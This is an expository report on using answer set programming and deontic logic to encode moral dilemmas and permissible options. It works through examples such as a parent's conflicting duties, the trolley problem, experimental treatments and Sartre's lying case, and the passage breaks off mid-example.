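# Multiple answer sets as representations of moral dilemmas and permissible options

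## Answer sets, duties and dilemmas: the basic ideas

Answer set programming is a method of solving problems by describing them in logical rules. A general-purpose program, called a solver, then computes every set of statements that fits the rules. Each such set is an answer set, and a list of rules may have one, several or none. The method goes back to *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988), which proposed a meaning for logic programs that contain negation. Many authors still use its term, stable model, for an answer set. *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard language that the field's solver competitions have used since 2013.

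Some researchers have used answer set programming to write down moral rules. Moral rules have exceptions and sometimes conflict, and a formalism that allows several solutions seems able to represent this. But the same two solutions can represent either two options a person may freely choose between or two duties, one of which the person must break, depending on how the programmer wrote the rules.

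### Rules and two kinds of negation

A rule has a head and a body, joined by the sign `:-`, which reads "if". When everything in the body holds, the head must hold too. A rule without a body is a fact. The body may contain the word `not`, as in this one-line program about breaking a stranger's window:

```
forbidden(break_window) :- not emergency.
```

No rule here yields `emergency`, so the prohibition follows. If the fact `emergency.` is added, the prohibition no longer follows. Hatschka (2022), in *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints*, gives this case as an example of a prohibition with an exception: the ban lapses when someone is hurt and breaking the window is the only way to give first aid. In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. Logicians call reasoning that lacks this property nonmonotonic. Berreby, Bourgne and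 Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, chose answer set programming for ethics partly because it supports nonmonotonic reasoning. They point out that people judge a theft differently once they learn of extenuating circumstances or of the alternatives the thief had.

The `not` in the window rule is default negation: `not p` holds when nothing in the program yields `p`. Strong negation, `-p`, is a firmer matter, because it holds only when the program has derived that `p` is false. Compare two rules for a parent who wants to go out:

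```
may_leave(child) :- not ill(child).
may_leave(child) :- -ill(child).
```

The upper rule lets the parent leave as long as nobody has reported an illness, while the lower rule requires a finding that the child is well. The word `not` makes this difference, which is a large one in a program that grants permissions. An answer set never contains both `p` and `-p`, but it may contain neither.

### The definition of an answer set

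If no rule contains `not`, finding the answer set is easy. Start from the facts, apply the rules until they yield nothing new, and stop. The result is the minimal model, the smallest set of statements that satisfies all the rules. (Standard languages also allow an "or" in the head of a rule, in which case there can be several minimal models.)

Default negation spoils this procedure. A rule with `not q` in its body depends on what is missing from the finished set, and while one is still building the set nobody can tell what will be missing. Gelfond and Lifschitz's way round this is to guess the finished set and then check the guess. The check uses a simplified program called the reduct, which *CASP Solutions for Planning in Hybrid Domains* (2017) defines in two steps. With a candidate set S in hand:

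1. Delete every rule whose body contains `not p` for some `p` in S. The guess blocks these rules.
2. Strip the remaining `not` expressions from the rules that are left. The guess makes them all true, so they no longer matter.
3. Compute the minimal model of what remains.
4. If that minimal model is exactly S, then S is an answer set. Otherwise it is not.

Hatschka illustrates the reduct with a program of two rules that block each other. With household names it becomes:

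```
stay :- not go.
go :- not stay.
```

There are two statements, so there are four candidates to check.

| Candidate | Reduct | Minimal model of the reduct | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {stay} | `stay.` | {stay} | yes |
| {go} | `go.` | {go} | yes |
| { } | `stay.` and `go.` | {stay, go} | no |
| {stay, go} | no rules left | { } | no |

The empty candidate fails because both rules would fire if neither statement held. The candidate with both statements fails because each statement blocks the only rule that could produce the other. That leaves two answer sets, and nothing in the program favours either.

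A program can also have no answer set, as with the single rule `p :- not p.` The reduct for the candidate { } yields `p`, and the reduct for {p} yields nothing, so neither candidate is an answer set. *2-ASP(Q) programs with weak constraints* (2026) calls a program "coherent" only if it has at least one answer set, so this one is incoherent.

The technical literature also uses a second version of the reduct. Calimeri and colleagues leave unchanged every rule whose body the candidate makes true, and drop the others. For programs as simple as the ones here, the two versions give the same answer sets.

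### The parent, the friend and the hospital

The standard language has a shorthand, the choice rule, for pairs of mutually blocking rules, which are tedious to write out. The rule `{a}.` lets an answer set include `a` or leave it out. `{a; b}.` does the same for two statements independently, and a programmer can add lower and upper bounds on how many to include. A hard constraint is a rule with nothing in its head, and it rules out candidate answer sets. For example, `:- a, b.` discards every candidate that contains both `a` and `b`. Programs commonly generate candidates with choice rules and then filter them with constraints, as *FOLASP* (2021) describes.

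Take a parent who has promised to meet a friend for dinner. The parent's child now needs to go to hospital, and there is no time for both. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, encode this situation, and a stripped-down version of it will serve as the base program from here on:

```
{do(meet); do(help)}.
:- do(meet), do(help).
```

The choice rule alone would give four answer sets: the parent only meets the friend, only helps the child, does both, or does neither. The constraint rules out doing both, which leaves {do(meet)}, {do(help)} and { }.

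One can confirm this by writing out the shorthand in full and computing the reduct. The choice about dinner stands for two rules, `do(meet) :- not skip(meet).` and `skip(meet) :- not do(meet).`, where `skip` is a helper that one ignores when reading the result. The choice about the hospital stands for a similar pair. If the guess is that the parent goes to dinner and skips the hospital, the reduct drops the rules for `skip(meet)` and `do(help)`. The other two rules become the facts `do(meet).` and `skip(help).`, which match the guess and satisfy the constraint. The same check works for going only to the hospital and for skipping both. If the guess is that the parent does both, the remaining rules also reproduce the guess, but it violates the constraint and so is not an answer set.

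The empty answer set is a solution like the other two, and it represents the case where the parent stays at home and does neither thing. A program with an empty answer set is therefore different from a program with no answer set. The base program allows this solution because its two lines describe only what the parent *can* do. They mention no promise or illness, and nothing in them makes it wrong to leave a sick child without help.

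Berreby and colleagues argue for starting this way, with a model of the world free of ethics and the moral rules as a separate layer on top. They criticize an earlier program for the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which someone can save five people from a runaway train at the cost of one. Pereira and Saptawijaya, who wrote that program, had labelled each killing as intentional or unintentional in the description of the events, so the program received the crucial moral judgment as an input instead of deriving it. The complaint seems fair, and it applies to any program in which the number of answer sets has a moral meaning, since the solver does not derive a verdict that the programmer has already put into the facts.

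Hatschka and colleagues' program differs from the base program in one detail. Instead of a choice rule, it uses a rule with two alternatives in its head, by which the agent either does an action or definitely does not. An answer set in which the parent goes to dinner therefore also contains the statement that the parent does not take the child to hospital. In the base program, the corresponding answer set just doesn't include the action of taking the child to hospital.

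### True in some answer sets, true in all

A statement can follow from a program with several answer sets in two senses. It is a brave consequence if it is true in at least one answer set, and a cautious consequence if it is true in all of them. In the base program, `do(meet)` and `do(help)` are both brave consequences, but neither is a cautious consequence because each is missing from two of the three answer sets. Their conjunction is not a brave consequence, because no answer set contains both. A list of brave consequences therefore does not show which statements can be true together.

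Cautious consequence gives an odd result when a program has no answer sets. In the standard language, a user can put a query to a program, and a query such as `do(help)?` is true if the statement is in all the answer sets. Calimeri and colleagues note that every query is true when there are no answer sets. This is because no answer set lacks the statement. So an incoherent program has every statement as a cautious consequence and none as a brave one.

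### Obligation, permission and prohibition

The moral side needs a vocabulary as well, and most of it comes from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with what one ought to do and may do. Georg Henrik von Wright made it a field of its own in 1951. The system that others compare theirs with is standard deontic logic. It adds to ordinary logic an operator O, where O*p* reads "it is obligatory that *p*", and defines the other notions from it:

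- *p* is permissible when not-*p* is not obligatory: P*p* = ¬O¬*p*.
- *p* is forbidden when not-*p* is obligatory: F*p* = O¬*p*.
- *p* is optional when neither *p* nor not-*p* is obligatory.

"Permissible" thus covers everything obligatory as well as everything optional. When people call an action *merely* permissible, they mean that it is optional. The division of all conduct into obligatory, optional and forbidden is centuries old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) shows that these categories are mutually exclusive only if obligations never conflict, that is, only if O*p* and O¬*p* are never true together. Standard deontic logic takes this as an axiom, O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Its other two principles are that every logical truth is obligatory, and that if O(*p* → *q*) and O*p* hold, then so does O*q*.

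The usual semantics for these formulas assigns each situation a set of acceptable possible worlds, which must contain at least one world. Something is obligatory if it holds in all the acceptable worlds and permissible if it holds in at least one. Replacing "acceptable worlds" with "answer sets" gives the definitions of cautious and brave consequence, respectively. The requirement of at least one acceptable world then becomes the requirement that the program be coherent, that is, have at least one answer set.

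This resemblance is probably the best reason to expect moral information from a set of answer sets, but it holds only if the program has already excluded every unacceptable course of action. The base program has not done this. In it, `do(meet)` is a brave consequence because the parent is able to go to dinner, which does not establish that going is morally permissible. Neglecting both the friend and the child is also "permissible" by the same test.

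### When duties collide

A conflict of duties arises when two duties apply and a person cannot fulfil both. The parent faces such a conflict, which may or may not be a moral dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a conflict is a genuine dilemma only if neither requirement overrides the other. One of the two most commonly cited examples comes from Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates asks whether one should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is not in his right mind. Most people find this easy to answer. Preventing harm matters more than returning the weapon on time, so the case is a conflict but not a dilemma.

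The parent's case is just as easy. Logicians named it Plato's Dilemma, but this report uses "dilemma" more strictly. The other common example, Jean-Paul Sartre's student, is harder to settle. In occupied France he felt bound to avenge his brother and fight the Germans, and equally bound to stay with his mother, because he was her only consolation. The case in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* is harder still. A camp guard tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and adds that he will have both killed if she refuses. Her duty to save one child can hardly override her duty to save the other, because they are the same duty.

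Philosophers disagree about whether genuine moral dilemmas exist. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that a good moral theory would not allow them. Those who deny dilemmas argue that even Sophie's real duty, all things considered, is to save one child or the other, and that she fulfils it whichever she picks. Defenders reply with more examples, but these settle little, because being unable to tell which duty prevails does not show that neither does.

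### How two duties become all duties

Standard deontic logic cannot describe even the parent's easy conflict without producing a contradiction, which takes five steps to derive.

1. The parent ought to meet the friend and ought to help the child: O(meet) and O(help).
2. Helping the child rules out meeting the friend. If a duty extends to whatever its fulfilment unavoidably involves, O(help) gives O(¬meet).
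3. Two obligations add up to an obligation to do both, so O(meet) and O(¬meet) give O(meet ∧ ¬meet).
4. Anything follows from a contradiction, so "(meet ∧ ¬meet) → *q*" is a logical truth for any *q* whatever. Every logical truth is obligatory: O((meet ∧ ¬meet) → *q*).
5. From steps 3 and 4, O*q*.

Since *q* can be anything, the parent now has a duty to sell the house and another duty not to, a result logicians call deontic explosion.

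Step 2 is open to challenge. Standard deontic logic extends duties only to their *logical* consequences, and dinner and the hospital exclude each other only because of the circumstances that evening. Someone could therefore accept O(meet) and O(help) but reject step 2. The contradiction returns if they also believe that "ought" implies "can", because the two duties still imply a duty to do both, which nobody can do. Step 2 is also unnecessary when the duties conflict directly, as when someone has promised one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to.

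Dropping the axiom that obligations never conflict does not stop the explosion, because none of the five steps uses that axiom. Other repairs give up one of the principles that the derivation does need: that duties extend to their consequences, that they add up, or that anything follows from a contradiction. Each of these stops the explosion but also blocks ordinary reasoning about unrelated duties, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Suppose that the person with the two promises about Jones also ought to visit Tom and, if visiting him, ought to give him a letter. Neither duty has anything to do with Jones, yet under any of the three repairs it no longer follows that this person ought to give Tom the letter.

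A formalism with several solutions looks attractive here. If one solution contains the duty to meet Jones and another the duty not to, then no solution contains both, and step 3 has no conflicting duties to combine. Each solution still allows all the ordinary inferences, including the one about Tom's letter. Philosophers first worked this out in default logic, an older relative of answer set programming whose solutions are called extensions. The review of *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that one account of "ought" in John Horty's book admits only what every extension supports, which keeps the resulting duties free of conflict. In the terms used here, these duties are cautious consequences.

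### Three readings

The moral meaning of having several solutions is still open at this point. A moral theory ought to guide action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas describes three situations it can leave a person in. More than one action may be right, so the person may choose any of them. The theory may recommend actions that exclude each other, or it may recommend nothing. Each situation roughly corresponds to a way people have interpreted a solver's output.

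Multiple answer sets can be read as permissible options or as the sides of a conflict. Someone who can afford a meaningful gift to only one of several good charities does no wrong in picking any of them, and a program with one answer set per charity represents these options well. When the answer sets represent a conflict, each shows one duty kept and the other broken. Sophie's case fits both readings. A program for it would have one answer set in which she saves her son and one in which she saves her daughter, and the opponent of dilemmas and the defender could both accept that program while disagreeing about what it means.

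The remaining reading looks for the dilemma in the absence of any solution. Write the parent's two duties into the base program as hard constraints:

```
:- not do(meet).
:- not do(help).
```

Staying at home now violates both of the new lines, and choosing only dinner or only the hospital violates one, so all three answer sets are eliminated. The duties themselves are still consistent, at least by the test that the philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed, which requires only that people can obey all the rules in some possible world. Without the line that forbids doing both, the program would have a single answer set, in which the parent keeps the promise and helps the child. Because the program has no answer sets while that line is in place, every statement, however absurd, becomes a cautious consequence, much as every obligation followed in standard deontic logic.

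## Several answer sets as permissible options

Hard constraints need not eliminate every answer set. If they remove only the courses of action that are wrong, the answer sets left over can represent the permissible ones. Take again the donor who can afford only one meaningful gift, and suppose that one of the three charities on the list is a fraud:

```
1 {give(food); give(water); give(sham)} 1.
fraud(sham).
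impermissible(C) :- give(C), fraud(C).
:- impermissible(C).
```

The bounds on either side of the braces require the donor to give to exactly one charity, so the choice rule generates three candidates. The moral rule in the third line derives the verdict atom `impermissible(sham)` in the candidate where the donor gives to the sham charity, and the constraint in the last line eliminates that candidate. Two answer sets remain, one for each honest charity.

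Programmers call this pattern generate and test. The choice rule generates candidates and the constraint tests them. Between the two, there are usually rules that define the concepts the constraint uses. In a program about ethics, these rules contain the moral theory and can take many lines.

### The trolley program of 2015

Berreby and colleagues applied the pattern to the trolley problem, combining its two best-known versions in one scene. A train is heading for five workers on the main track. One person is walking on a side track, and another is standing on a bridge over the main track. The agent can throw a switch, which sends the train onto the side track and kills the person there, or push the person on the bridge into the train's path, where their body will stop it. Most people asked about these cases accept throwing the switch and reject the push, although each kills one person to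 save five.

Berreby and colleagues chose as their moral theory the doctrine of double effect, a traditional set of conditions under which an act with both good and bad effects is permissible. The act itself must be good or neutral, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, the agent must intend only the good effect, and the good must be at least as great as the bad. They merge the conditions on means and intention because they hold that using an event as a means amounts to intending it.

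To apply these conditions, the program has to work out what causes what. It describes events by their preconditions and effects. One event is a consequence of another if a chain of effects and preconditions leads from the earlier to the later. An event prevents another if it takes away one of the other's preconditions while the rest hold, and the other event then fails to happen. With these two relations the merged condition becomes four rules. One of them, with plainer names and without the time points, amounts to this:

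```
impermissible(Act) :- does(Act), causes(Act,Harm), prevents(Harm,Other),
                      undesirable(Harm), undesirable(Other).
```

An event is undesirable if it violates a right, such as the right to life. Pushing the person off the bridge makes the train hit them, which prevents it from hitting the five workers. Both collisions are undesirable, so the rule makes pushing impermissible. Throwing the switch also leads to a deadly collision, but that collision saves nobody. The five are safe once the train leaves the main track, and they would be safe even if the side track were empty. No rule therefore makes throwing the switch impermissible. Because one person dies and five are saved, it also satisfies the condition that the good be as great as the bad.

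Two further lines, simplified in the same way, turn these verdicts into a selection:

```
1 {does(push); does(switch)} 1.
:- does(Act), impermissible(Act).
```

The agent must either throw the switch or push at the start, but not both, and the constraint discards any answer set in which the agent does something impermissible. Berreby and colleagues write that this leaves "no, one or a number of stable models", each of which represents a permissible action. In their scene, only the answer set in which the agent throws the switch remains. When they disable the constraint, the answer set with the push returns, and it includes the verdict that pushing is impermissible. The rules derive that verdict either way, but the constraint keeps it out of the output, so a user has to disable the constraint to see what is wrong with pushing.

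Whether only one answer set survives depends on the choice rule's lower bound, which has little to do with double effect. The published program sets this bound to 1, so the agent doesn't have the option of doing nothing. With a lower bound of 0, an answer set in which the agent stands by and the five workers die would also survive, because the moral rules apply only to what the agent does. Throwing the switch would then be one of two permissible options, whereas in the published program it appears to be the only one. With the bound at 1, if the five stood on the side track and the one on the main track, throwing the switch would also be impermissible, and the program would have no answer set.

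### Counting answer sets and counting options

Suppose a programmer adds the line `{umbrella}.` to the charity program, so that the donor may or may not carry an umbrella. The program now has four answer sets, since each gift occurs once with the umbrella and once without. Ten independent details of this kind would give 2,048 answer sets, but the donor would still have two permissible gifts to choose from.

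This problem does not arise in the trolley program because everything in it follows from the agent's choice, which is true of few larger programs. The answer set that Berreby and colleagues print for the switch contains 18 statements. One records the choice, and the other 17 describe what follows from it, including where the train runs, what it hits and what does not happen as a result.

Comparing answer sets only by the statements that describe actions solves this problem. If P is the set of those statements, one reduces each answer set S to S ∩ P and counts identical results once. *Solution Enumeration for Projected Boolean Search* defines projection this way for search problems in general, and notes that the discarded variables can produce many redundant solutions when they vary independently. If P consists of the three possible gifts, the four answer sets of the umbrella program reduce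 to {give(food)} and {give(water)}. Clingo, a widely used solver, can project while it searches, so there is no need to list 2,048 answer sets first. *Treewidth and Counting Projected Answer Sets* (2019) studies counting projected answer sets as a separate computational problem.

A user can also see too few options. According to the clingo guide by its developers, Potassco, the solver computes one answer set by default, and the user must add the argument 0 to get them all. Anyone who runs the charity program without that argument sees only one charity and could easily mistake it for a recommendation.

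Which statements belong in P is partly a moral question. If P lists only the gifts, giving kindly and giving in order to humiliate the recipient count as the same option. If P also lists the tone of the covering letter, the donor has more options but cannot help any more people.

Free atoms cause a more serious problem when they stand for facts that the donor does not know. Suppose nobody has checked the water charity's books, so the original program gets the extra line `{fraud(water)}.` It now has three answer sets. In two of them the donor gives to the food charity, with the water charity honest in one and fraudulent in the other. In the third the donor gives to the water charity, which is honest. Projected onto gifts, the list is the same as before, and the unchecked charity is still on it. Reading this list as the permissible options makes permission a brave consequence, so an option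 needs only one favourable set of facts to qualify. The donor would want to know which gifts are permissible whatever the facts turn out to be, but the projected list cannot show this because it omits the facts.

### Putting all the verdicts in one answer set

A rule can refer only to statements in the same answer set. If each option has its own answer set, no rule can compare one option with another, so a theory such as utilitarianism, which tells people to do whatever has the best results, cannot be written as rules and hard constraints of this kind. Berreby and colleagues had already run into this difficulty in 2015. One way to find out what an action prevents is to compare what happens with and without it, but they would have had to process the answer sets after the solver had finished. They instead defined prevention through hypothetical causal chains, which fit into a single answer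 set.

Two years later, in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) moved the options into one answer set. Their program runs several simulations side by side and labels every statement about what happens with its simulation, so a patient can be dead in `sim1` and alive in `sim2` without contradiction. The programmer lists the options as facts. For example, `performs(sim1,doctor,give(alpha),0).` represents a doctor giving a treatment called Alpha at the start of the first simulation. Two more facts assign the treatments Beta and Gamma to the other simulations.

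A moral theory can now refer to all three. Act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its own results, takes two rules, shown here with some of the names changed:

```
imp(actUti,A) :- total(A,N), total(B,M), M > N.
per(actUti,A) :- option(A), not imp(actUti,A).
```

Here `total` is the sum of an action's good results minus its bad ones. The first rule makes an action impermissible if some other action has a greater total. The second makes an action permissible unless some rule makes it impermissible. Each verdict atom also includes the name of its theory, so one answer set can record that a treatment is permissible under one theory and impermissible under another. The program covers eight theories and has no constraint that removes anything. It outputs a list of judgments, and the user decides what to do with them.

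The default in the second rule is convenient because a theory then has to specify only what it forbids. But any gap in the rules then becomes a permission, as when the parent could leave because nobody had reported an illness. The code printed by Berreby and colleagues contains such a gap. It labels the principle that benefits must outweigh costs `benCosts`, but its rule for double effect requires a verdict labelled `benefitsCosts`. No rule produces that verdict, so as printed the condition never applies, and a treatment that kills more people than it cures would pass the doctrine of double effect. Their results table lists that treatment as impermissible, so the code they ran was presumably correct.

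### Three treatments and eight theories

The example in the 2017 paper concerns a doctor with three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. The figures are for 100 patients each.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Cured minus killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Gamma has the best balance, but 30 of its 50 cures require an organ transplant, and the organs come from the 30 patients the treatment kills.

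Berreby and colleagues evaluate the treatments twice. In the first run, what is good is being helpful: a cure counts for it, a death counts against it, and leaving a patient as before counts for nothing. In the second run, what is good is respect for the right to life. These are the treatments that six of the eight theories permit:

| Theory | Good = helpfulness | Good = right to life |
|---|---|---|
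| Least bad consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits outweigh costs | Beta, Gamma | all three |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | all three | all three |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |
| Ban on killing | none | none |

Most of the first column follows from the figures. Act utilitarianism selects Gamma because it saves 20 extra lives. The principle of least bad consequence compares only the worst consequence of each treatment, so it selects the one with 20 deaths over those with 25 or 30. The doctrine of double effect rejects Alpha because it does more harm than good, and Gamma because it uses deaths as a means to cures, which leaves Beta. Rule utilitarianism judges a class of actions by its combined results. The doctor places all three treatments under the rule of giving "uncertain cures", whose total is −5 + 5 + 20 = 20. The rule is therefore beneficial,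 and all three treatments are permissible, including Alpha.

In the second column, act utilitarianism switches from Gamma to Alpha, the only treatment that kills more patients than it cures. It switches because one line in the definition of the good counts an event as good if it involves people and does not violate their right to life. A patient who stays ill now counts as much as one who recovers, so Alpha scores 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, Beta 50 and Gamma 40. It's hard to believe that anyone who cares about the right to life would choose a treatment for this reason. *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, a longer French version by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), drops this rule and counts an event as good only if it restores a right or prevents something bad.

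The French version also returns to the trolley. It places two people on the side track instead of one, so that the theories give different verdicts, and evaluates both actions within one answer set. Act utilitarianism permits only the push, which now kills one person fewer than the switch. Double effect permits only the switch, a principle that requires benefits to outweigh harms permits both, and a ban on causing death rules out both. Generate and test could not have displayed this last result, because a constraint that removes both actions also removes every statement about them. With verdict atoms, the program has one answer set containing two negative judgments. Doing nothing is still missing from the options, so an agent who accepts the ban cannot learn from the program whether standing by is any better.

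### Does comparing actions leave a single winner?

Some of the eight theories judge an action by itself, as the ban on killing does, while others compare it with the alternatives. Berreby and colleagues (2017) count least bad consequence, act utilitarianism and rule utilitarianism among the theories that compare, and claim that these theories "yield a unique permissible action". If this were true, a utilitarian program could never leave an agent with several permissible options for multiple answer sets to represent.

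The paper's tables contradict this claim, because rule utilitarianism permits all three treatments in both runs. The paper acknowledges in the next sentences that this theory is peculiar and permits either all or none of the actions under a rule, but that is a large exception in a class of three theories.

Act utilitarianism picks one treatment in each run only because the totals differ. Its rule forbids an action when another has a strictly greater total. If a fourth treatment cured 40 patients and killed 20, its balance would be 20, the same as Gamma's, and both would be permissible. Utilitarians have no objection to this, because the theory gives no ground for forbidding either of two equally good actions when nothing is better.

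An actual tie appears in the French version, where Berreby and colleagues divide the 100 patients into 20 groups of five and represent each group's death as a separate event. The worst single event is then the death of five people whichever treatment the doctor picks, so the principle of least bad consequence permits all three treatments. If the program adds up all the deaths each treatment causes before comparing them, it again permits only Alpha. The number of permissible options changed from one to three and back because of how finely the programmer had divided the events, although the same patients died each time.

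The French version drops the claim of uniqueness and replaces it with a better distinction, between theories that maximize and theories that set a fixed standard. A maximizing theory permits any action that no alternative beats, so it always permits at least one, and it permits several when there is a tie or when some actions cannot be ranked against each other. Under a fixed standard, it is possible that no action qualifies. Rule utilitarianism, as programmed here, compares actions but still sets a fixed standard, since it rejects any rule whose total is below zero. In one run of the French version, Beta and Gamma fall under one rule and Alpha under another, and the doctor also holds that taking organs from the dead shows them disrespect. The 30 transplants lower Gamma's balance from 20 to −10. Both rules then have a total of −5, so rule utilitarianism forbids every treatment, although it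 permitted three actions in another run.

When a principle compares options, adding a new one can make existing ones impermissible. The principle of least bad consequence permits all three of the original treatments, but if a fourth is added that cures some patients and kills nobody, the principle permits only the new one. This cannot happen in the donor program, because its moral rule applies to each gift separately. Adding a fourth charity to the choice rule would leave the answer sets for food and water in place.

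### Sartre's two lies

Benjamin Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia have since applied the same approach to lying in *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2025). Their case comes from Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939), set in the Spanish Civil War. Falangists are interrogating the anarchist Pablo Ibbieta to find out where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Pablo thinks Ramon is staying with his family, but Ramon is in the cemetery. In their retelling, Pablo lies twice. First he names Madrid, which is false, and Ramon is safe. Under further pressure he names the cemetery, which he also believes to be false, and the Falangists go there and kill Ramon.

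The story resembles a dispute of the 1790s between Kant and the French writer Benjamin Constant over whether one may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is. The program includes Kant's position, that lying is always wrong, under the name deontologism. Constant's position, named principialism in the program, treats honesty as a duty with exceptions and has two variants. One excuses a lie to somebody who does not deserve the truth, and the other excuses a lie that leads to a better outcome than honesty would. Consequentialism also has two variants, one based on the results Pablo expects and the other on the actual results.

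In the full paper, *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (October 2026), Icard, Bourgne and colleagues rebuilt the program and reached partly different verdicts.

| Theory | Lies permitted in 2025 | Lies permitted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deontologism | neither | neither |
| Principialism, truth not deserved | both | both |
| Principialism, honesty would be worse | Madrid | both |
| Consequentialism, expected results | Madrid | Madrid, followed by an escape |
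| Consequentialism, actual results | neither | Madrid |

Sartre's story and the names of the theories are the same in 2025 and 2026, so the differences must come from the modelling. In 2025, the theory based on actual results combined the consequences of both lies, so Ramon's death counted against the Madrid lie even though that lie had protected him. In 2026, each reply belongs to a separate decision, and the Madrid lie is permissible.

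The verdict on the cemetery lie under the second form of principialism now depends on what Pablo believes. He expects that the truth would get Ramon killed, which has a value of −4 in the program. If he names the cemetery, he expects the Falangists to find nobody there and punish him for the lie, which has a value of −3. Given these beliefs, lying is the better option, so the theory excuses it even though Ramon dies. Someone who thinks that this form of Constant's view should depend on the facts will prefer the 2025 verdict. The program cannot settle that disagreement, but the programmer has to choose between Pablo's beliefs and the facts in order to write it.

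Permissibility here also depends on which alternatives are available. Icard and colleagues first judge each of Pablo's possible statements on the assumption that he has no better alternative, such as silence or a later escape. On that assumption, the theory of expected results permits both lies. Their program then adds the options of staying silent and of escaping while the Falangists are checking Madrid. Naming Madrid and escaping is the only decision that Pablo believes will harm nobody, so the theory now permits only that decision and rules out the cemetery lie, which it previously allowed.

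A variant tests the exceptions by having a good friend ask where Ramon is. The friend has a private motive to kill him but is not a murderer in the program's terms. The variant only removes the facts about murderers and changes no rules. The two forms of principialism now give different results for the lie of naming the cemetery. The first forbids it because a friend still deserves the truth, while the second permits it because honesty would do greater harm.

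The 2026 program also combines the two designs, which gives its answer sets a different meaning. Each one represents a decision open to Pablo, consisting of a reply and, where there is an opportunity, an attempt to escape. Deontologism condemns every lie, but the answer sets in which Pablo lies remain in the output, so the number of answer sets should not be read as the number of things he may do. Icard and colleagues call an evaluation local if it depends only on the decision being judged. A ban on lying is local, and the program can apply it while it generates the decisions. They call an evaluation global if it requires comparing the decision with what else the agent could have done. For global evaluations, the program needs an additional layer that represents the different situations together.

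### Combinations of actions and uncertain outcomes

A choice rule has a clear advantage over parallel simulations when an agent can do several things at once. If a person may do or skip each of ten independent good deeds, one line generates all 1,024 combinations, and constraints remove those that involve something wrong. Parallel simulations would need 1,024 labels, and the single answer set would have to contain the full course of events for each. The treatment program avoids this problem by allowing only one action per simulation. Berreby and colleagues named plans with several actions as future work in 2017, and again in the French version.

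The French version sketches a way to join the two methods. A choice rule first generates the scenarios, each in a separate answer set. Another step then gives each scenario its own label and merges the records of what happened. The moral rules run on the merged record, where they can compare all the scenarios with one another. The programmer doesn't have to write out the scenarios by hand, but the merged record still grows with the number of scenarios.

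A program that puts all its verdicts in each answer set can also use multiple answer sets to represent something other than permissible options. Berreby and colleagues remark that their treatment program always has exactly one answer set, and that with some adjustments it could in theory be rewritten in Prolog, an older logic programming language that doesn't support multiple answer sets. They expect to need several answer sets once they add other agents, actions with uncertain effects or incomplete observations. For example, if Gamma might or might not cause an epidemic of infections, the program would have two answer sets, one for each outcome, and each would contain verdicts on all three treatments, Alpha, Beta and Gamma. Gamma could be permissible in one answer set and impermissible in the other.

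## Several answer sets as a conflict between duties

The donor's program has two answer sets because the donor owes nothing to either charity in particular. A program about the parent with a dinner date and a sick child can also have two answer sets, although the parent has two duties at once. This happens when the programmer writes each duty as a default, a rule that applies unless something rules it out, and fulfilling one duty rules out the other.

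### Two duties that block each other

The parent's evening then takes two facts and four rules:

```
promised.
ill.
do(meet) :- promised, not -do(meet).
do(help) :- ill, not -do(help).
-do(help) :- do(meet).
-do(meet) :- do(help).
```

The two rules with `not` express the duties. A parent who has promised to meet the friend does so unless the program derives that the parent does not. The duty to the child works the same way. The last two rules describe the circumstances, in which a parent who is at dinner is not taking a child to hospital, and vice versa.

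To check the answer sets, we first guess that the parent goes to dinner. This guess contains the program's two facts, along with `do(meet)` and `-do(help)`. Because `-do(help)` is in the guess, the reduct drops the duty to the child. Because `-do(meet)` is not, the reduct keeps the duty to the friend but removes its `not` condition, leaving `do(meet) :- promised.` The minimal model of the reduct contains the two facts, then `do(meet)`, then `-do(help)`. This matches the guess, so the guess is an answer set. The table shows this case and three others, leaving out the two facts.

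| Guess | Duties left in the reduct | The rules then yield | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `do(meet)`, `-do(help)` | to the friend | `do(meet)`, `-do(help)` | yes |
| `do(help)`, `-do(meet)` | to the child | `do(help)`, `-do(meet)` | yes |
| nothing | both | both actions and both negations | no |
| `-do(meet)`, `-do(help)` | neither | nothing | no |

The parent can no longer stay at home and do neither thing, which the base program allowed. The duty to the friend now lapses only if the program derives `-do(meet)`, and it derives that only when the parent helps the child. In these answer sets, a duty goes unfulfilled only because fulfilling the other one prevents it.

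The program needs both of its last two rules. Without the final line, nothing can yield `-do(meet)`, so the parent always goes to dinner, and the program has a single answer set in which the child stays at home. Omitting a line about the circumstances therefore ranks the friend above the child. Replacing both lines with the base program's constraint, `:- do(meet), do(help).`, would leave the program with no answer set, because the constraint can rule out doing both but cannot override either duty.

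### Ganascia's program for lying to a murderer

Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, used mutual blocking in a program about the case that divided Kant and Constant, the murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. He wrote one program each for Aristotle, Kant and Constant. The one he calls Aristotelian tells the agent to choose the least unjust action, and it defines "just" and "unjust" through each other's absence. With shorter names, the two rules are:

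```
just(A) :- worst(A,C), worst(B,D), worse(D,C), not unjust(A).
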